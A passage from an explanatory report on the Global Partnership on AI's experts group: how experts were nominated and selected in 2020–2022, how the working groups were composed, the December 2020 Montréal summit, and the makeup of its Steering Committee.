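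Few published arguments exist for or against GPAI's use of nominations. The first practical argument for nominations is speed. The G7 agreed on 28 May 2020 to launch GPAI, and less than three weeks later Australia had five names and Slovenia had its nine experts. The Responsible AI group met on 31 July. When GPAI planned an open call for 2022, it allowed 45 days for applications alone. A call of that length, opened on the day of the launch, 15 June, would have closed on 30 July, leaving one day to assess candidates before the group met.

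Governments might also listen more to people they had picked. Bryson welcomed the arrangement for roughly this reason, telling the Hertie School that, with so many governments behind them, the experts would probably have "real impact". A final report by the consultancy PwC for Japan's economy ministry says that a domestic committee met five times, bringing together 14 Japanese experts in GPAI and other interested parties to exchange views. The ministry used the discussions in its analysis of AI policy abroad. The project also arranged for experts to attend GPAI's online meetings to collect information about the debates there, which was useful to the ministry but made the experts look a little like delegates.

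The first objection to this process is its lack of published criteria. An outsider could not tell why Australia had chosen its five experts over others, or whether it had considered anyone outside the universities. Each government chose separately, so nobody was clearly responsible for the balance of the whole group.

There was also a risk that governments would pass over their critics. Sadler wondered how GPAI membership fitted with Australia's "robodebt" scheme, in which an algorithm compared tax and welfare records and automatically issued debt notices. The government had conceded that the scheme was unlawful and that it would have to repay more than A$700 million. The same government then chose Australia's experts on the responsible use of AI. It had an obvious interest in avoiding critics, though nothing suggests that it did so.

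Germany's choice of Spielkamp is a counterexample. He ran AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that scrutinizes automated decisions. In its announcement, AlgorithmWatch called itself "one of the very few civil society organizations" with a place in GPAI and left open the possibility of arguing for bans on some uses of AI. A government could nominate an expert who might challenge it, but no known rule required it to do so.

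More explicit criticism of such procedures came later, in the debate about the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended open nominations and experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government". It also proposed that companies and civil society have their own advisory councils. Two civil society organizations, Global Partners Digital and ECNL, wanted public calls, conflict-of-interest rules and an independent nomination committee, according to CADE's *GPD and ECNL call for rights-based design of UN's new AI governance*. The UN did hold a public call for the panel's 40 unpaid seats, announced in its *Open Call for Candidates*.

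The Oxford standard would have excluded Yeong and Villarreal from GPAI's Data Governance group, along with its members from Hitachi and the software company DataRobot. But GPAI mixed these backgrounds on purpose, so this objection applies to multistakeholder groups in general. The demand for open nominations applies more directly to GPAI, which could have invited applications and still kept its mix of members.

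Conflicts of interest were also a practical problem. Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society was one of two Data Governance group members labelled as French. That autumn, the Responsible AI group and its pandemic subgroup both hired The Future Society to write their reports, giving it two of GPAI's first contracts. Miailhe was not listed as a member of the Responsible AI group, and there is no evidence that he had any part in the decision, but no conflict-of-interest rule from 2020 is known.

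### Self-nomination in 2021 and the rules of 2022

In 2021, GPAI opened a second route, through which it planned to admit 15 self-nominated experts to a community of 100 to 150. They were the first experts who did not need a sponsor. Candidates submitted a CV, a statement of interest and a form about their background, and could add a reference letter. An undated version of the instructions, *Guide to fill this application form* from CEIMIA, the Montréal centre, limited the statement to 500 words and asked for evidence of impact and of support for GPAI's values. The two Centres of Expertise ran the competition, the Steering Committee selected the experts and the Council approved the selection. By then, GPAI had also lengthened experts' terms to three years.

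The November 2022 revision went further, limiting each member to three nominations, compared with the nine that Germany and Slovenia had in 2020. GPAI also limited the total number of experts to six times the number of members. Even if every member used all its nominations, half the places would have remained open to self-nominated experts, though GPAI did not have to fill them.

The new rules also addressed some of the weaknesses of the 2020 process. GPAI's governing bodies had to seek a balance between the two routes and between stakeholder groups, as well as diversity of nationality and gender. Experts had to declare that they had no conflict of interest and withdraw from decisions in which they had a personal stake. People from the public sector could still be experts but could not chair the MEG. Experts did not have to be nationals of a member country, so a specialist in Ghana could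 apply without UNESCO's help.

Governments still made the final decision. The Executive Council, where every member had a representative, appointed all experts, including those who had nominated themselves. It acted on a recommendation from the Steering Committee, where government representatives now held half the seats and could also block a candidate.

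## Who the first experts were and how they met in December 2020

GPAI had about 130 experts when they first met as a single body, online, on 3 and 4 December 2020. They belonged to the four Working Groups and the pandemic subgroup, each of which published a report listing its members. Only two people belonged to two of these teams. Alice Oh, a South Korean computer scientist, was in the Responsible AI group and co-chaired the pandemic subgroup. Blaž Zupan of the University of Ljubljana was in the pandemic subgroup and the Innovation and Commercialization group.

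### How large the groups were

The co-chairs had announced their groups' sizes between August and the autumn, and the November lists seldom match those figures.

| Group | Experts announced earlier | Members on the November list | Observers in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 32 | 30 | 7 |
| Data Governance | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| Future of Work | 27 | 25 | 1 |
| Innovation and Commercialization | 28 | 29 | 9 |
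| Pandemic subgroup | 22 | 21 | 2 |

Some of the differences come from how observers were counted. In September, *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's Pandemic Response* listed 22 experts from 14 countries in the subgroup, including Cyrus Hodes of the AI Initiative, who was only an observer by November. The later report lists a slightly smaller subgroup but 16 countries or international bodies, because it counts who nominated the members rather than the countries where they worked, which adds the OECD and Mexico.

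The Data Governance group had 27 experts "plus two observers", as GPAI's summary correctly states. GPAI's full report is worded as if the 27 included the observers. The group had gained one member since Tennison published her list in the summer, because Japan now had two.

*An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Innovation*, by Soulié-Fogelman and Gagné, listed 28 members of the Innovation and Commercialization group. Luis Octavio Solís Sánchez, an engineer at a Mexican university, joined later, bringing the total to 29. GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Groupe Report* (2020) gave a total of 30, which is correct only if it includes the OECD's observer. Most of the other eight observers were patent lawyers or worked in intellectual property, and were probably there for a subgroup on that subject that was due to report in 2021.

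Two of the figures are harder to explain. Harayama and Bauer, in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on the future*, listed 27 members of the Future of Work group. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020) repeats that total but names only 25 people. Susan Lund of the McKinsey Global Institute and Olivia Erdélyi of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand are missing from its contributors, though Erdélyi still appears as a member of one of the subgroups. Bengio and Chatila announced 32 members for Responsible AI, but that group has 30 names, and adding its three observers would make 33. The co-chairs may have been counting places that nominators had not yet filled.

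### Where the experts worked

The Responsible AI group published the most about itself. According to GPAI's report, 63% of the group's 30 members were in academia, 17% in the private sector, 13% in non-profits and 7% in the public sector, which works out to 19, five, four and two people. Fourteen came from technical fields such as machine learning, and 16 from the social and human sciences or related professions, including philosophy, anthropology, journalism and economics. Twelve of the 30 were women.

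The five from the private sector were evidently Jack Clark of OpenAI, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, David Sadek of the French defence and electronics company Thales, and Dyan Gibbens of the American drone company Trumbull Unmanned. The other experts included Wanda Muñoz, a Mexican consultant on disarmament and help for victims of armed violence, and Roger Taylor of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the British government.

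The pandemic subgroup was more technical. Most of its members applied AI to medical problems such as imaging or predicting clinical risk. By GPAI's count, 13 of the 21 were academics, three worked for companies, three worked in the public sector, one worked for a non-profit and one for an international organization. Fifteen were men.

The other three groups published no such breakdown, but their lists show where people worked. In Data Governance, about half the 27 members were at universities or research institutes. Six came from business, counting a law firm and two industry associations, and another six from non-profits or similar organizations. The remaining two were the officials from Singapore and Mexico.

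The Future of Work group was the most academic, with 19 of its 25 listed members at universities or research institutes. Only two worked for companies: Lay Lim Teo of the consultancy Accenture and Sean Hinton, who ran SkyHive. The group's report cited work by one of its best-known academics, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, on how many jobs machines could take over.

About a dozen of the 29 members of the Innovation and Commercialization group ran or worked for companies, from start-ups to SK Telecom and the Royal Bank of Canada. Another member, Salma Jalife Villalón, was then an undersecretary at Mexico's communications ministry. According to the list's country labels, twelve of the fifteen founders had two experts each, as did UNESCO. This fits the norm of two experts per GPAI member that the Data Governance list suggests.

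Across all five lists, researchers held slightly more than half the places. GPAI was multistakeholder, but company executives were much more likely to work on commercialising AI than on its effects on jobs.

### Who was missing

The Responsible AI group admitted that its membership was unbalanced. "We would like to achieve a better balance in coming months and years," its members wrote in the summary published by GPAI, explaining that making AI responsible would require all stakeholders. They also wanted more women and members from more countries, particularly from the Global South. The pandemic subgroup made almost the same admission.

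Trade unions had the fewest experts. Oliver Suchy of the German Trade Union Confederation seems to have been the only trade unionist among the 130. He sat on three of the six subgroups in Future of Work, which suggests that his colleagues wanted a union view in more discussions than one person could easily cover. Non-profits had four seats in Responsible AI but only one in the pandemic subgroup. Few experts came from large technology companies. OpenAI, DeepMind and IBM each had one person, but nobody on the lists worked for Amazon, Apple, Facebook or Microsoft.

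The regional gaps were wider. The members of the Responsible AI group worked in 17 countries, none of them in Africa. Across the five lists, nobody worked in the Middle East or China. India and Mexico, both founding members, accounted for 18 experts, and only five others worked in the Global South: two in Ghana and one each in South Africa, Sri Lanka and Argentina. Four of these five names have UNESCO's label beside them, and UNESCO probably recommended the fifth, Carolina Aguerre in Argentina, since Argentina was not a member.

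This was especially awkward for the Responsible AI group, which had just endorsed The Future Society's finding that many initiatives in the field had failed to gather representative input and risked losing credibility as a result. As a stopgap, the Data Governance group began in October to catalogue specialists from the Global South whom it could invite to open events, but these invitations gave them no say in the group's decisions. Wider representation had to wait until new countries joined and, in 2021, experts could nominate themselves.

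### The Montréal summit

GPAI called the meeting the Montréal Summit, although the pandemic had moved it online. The Montréal centre organized it, and Canada began its year as chair of the Council. Prime Minister Trudeau opened the event by warning about unchecked digital technology, according to Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* (2020).

More than 200 experts took part, along with 14 people of ministerial rank from nine countries, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. At least five of the founding countries therefore sent nobody at that level. The five groups had only about 150 people, including observers, so at least 50 of the experts must have been guests or newcomers. The first Plenary was therefore a conference as well as a meeting of the experts group, much as Canada and France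 had planned in 2019.

The sessions followed the five teams' subjects. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a member of the pandemic subgroup, chaired one discussion, according to CSER's *GPAI AI and Pandemic Response report and video* (2020). The programme also included education, which the Responsible AI group later dropped as a subject. *Catherine Régis at GPAI* (2020) advertises an hour-long panel on access to AI in education, with Régis and Muñoz from that group and an outside speaker, Sasha Rubel.

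All five teams had reports to present. The Responsible AI group brought The Future Society's survey. The pandemic subgroup brought a similar study of AI tools for fighting COVID-19, which found that projects struggled with privacy rules, poor data and public distrust. In Mexico, for example, the developers of a tool for diagnosing the disease from scans could not persuade local hospitals that it would save doctors work. The subgroup concluded that the insistence on privacy was causing "missed opportunities" and wanted a new balance. Its members were mainly people who needed medical data for their research, so one might expect them to reach that conclusion, though it may be right.

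Christiane Wendehorst, the Vienna law professor, led the writing of the Data Governance group's framework, which set out a common vocabulary and sorted future work into technical, legal and organizational approaches. The group had published a draft on 3 November and given outsiders two weeks to comment. It had also hired a consortium led by the University of Edinburgh to study the role of data in AI. The consortium made five recommendations, including guidelines on sharing data across borders and research into "data injustice", a subject close to that of the work Gillwald would soon lead.

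The Future of Work group did its own fieldwork, for which its members wrote a questionnaire covering why an organization had introduced an AI system, whether workers had helped design it and how it affected their jobs. In the 53 workplace cases they collected, AI more often supported human work than replaced it, and some systems seemed to improve working conditions. But the members had looked for varied cases rather than a representative sample, and they noted that many answers came from people committed to developing AI, who are unlikely to report that their system made work worse. The finding that companies needed more dialogue with unions and employers' organizations is more convincing, because it went against the respondents' interests.

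In the Innovation and Commercialization working group, one subgroup listed 13 challenges for companies, such as access to data, money and talent, along with 13 solutions. Another advised governments on what they should and should not do to support the industry. The members warned that not everyone agreed with every statement.

### Joanna Shields and the experts' representatives

Joanna Shields chaired the Plenary. She had been an executive at Google and Facebook and then Britain's minister for internet safety and security, and in 2020 she ran BenevolentAI, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs. She joined GPAI as a British nominee, according to GPAI's *Joanna Shields*, and sat in the pandemic subgroup. As chair of the Plenary she also co-chaired the Steering Committee. The 2022 rules gave the other co-chair's seat to the government chairing the Council, which in 2020 would have been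 Canada.

In *Why This Matters*, her opening speech on 4 December, Shields (2020) recalled that the technology companies of her early career had promised equality and connection but gave little thought to the damage they might do. She wanted GPAI to put safeguards in place earlier this time. She said of the experts that "the composition of our membership must reflect that of society". She also called for AI to help mend a "broken drug development system". Her company worked in that field, and drug discovery was among the topics the Responsible AI group had just proposed for a committee, though nothing suggests that she steered the group towards it.

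It is not clear how Joanna Shields got the post. *About Joanna*, on her website, dates her election to both positions to November 2020, before the summit. GPAI's 2021 FAQ says the experts elect their chair by majority vote. If they did so in 2020, the voters would have been the roughly 130 members of the five teams. No known document from that year confirms this, names another candidate or gives the number of votes.

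The French AI news site ActuIA published a list of who held the Steering Committee's non-government seats:

- Joanna Shields, as chair of the Plenary
- Ashley Llorens, for science
- Francesca Rossi, for industry
- Carly Kind, for civil society
- Christina Colclough, for labour
- the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in the seat for international organizations

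Only Shields and Rossi were on the lists of the five teams. The others must have reached the committee by another route, but no published account explains who nominated them or who could vote. Shields described Colclough as "newly elected", so there was some kind of vote for at least that seat. Colclough had long worked on technology policy for the international labour movement. Her election gave labour one of the six non-government seats, a much larger share than it had in the Working Groups, where Suchy was its only representative.

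The British government counted Shields's position among its successes. In answer to a parliamentary question (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*), it mentioned her as co-chair just after praising what "UK representatives" had contributed to GPAI, although experts were not supposed to represent a country.

### The governments on the Steering Committee

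Macron announced at the summit that Italy, Japan and the United States had been elected to join Canada and France on the committee. He thanked the three on 3 December, but India Education Diary dates the Council's first meeting to 4 December. Unless one of the dates is wrong, the members voted before their ministers first met, perhaps in writing. This report also has no record of the candidates or the votes. Macron's wording suggests that Canada and France did not have to stand for election, presumably because one was chairing the Council and the other was next in line.

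All five governments belonged to the G7. The eight founders outside the G7, including India and Mexico, had no seat on the committee that would plan the experts' work. Neither did Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland or Spain, which joined GPAI at the summit. GPAI's 2022 rules changed this by reserving one of the government seats for an emerging or developing country.
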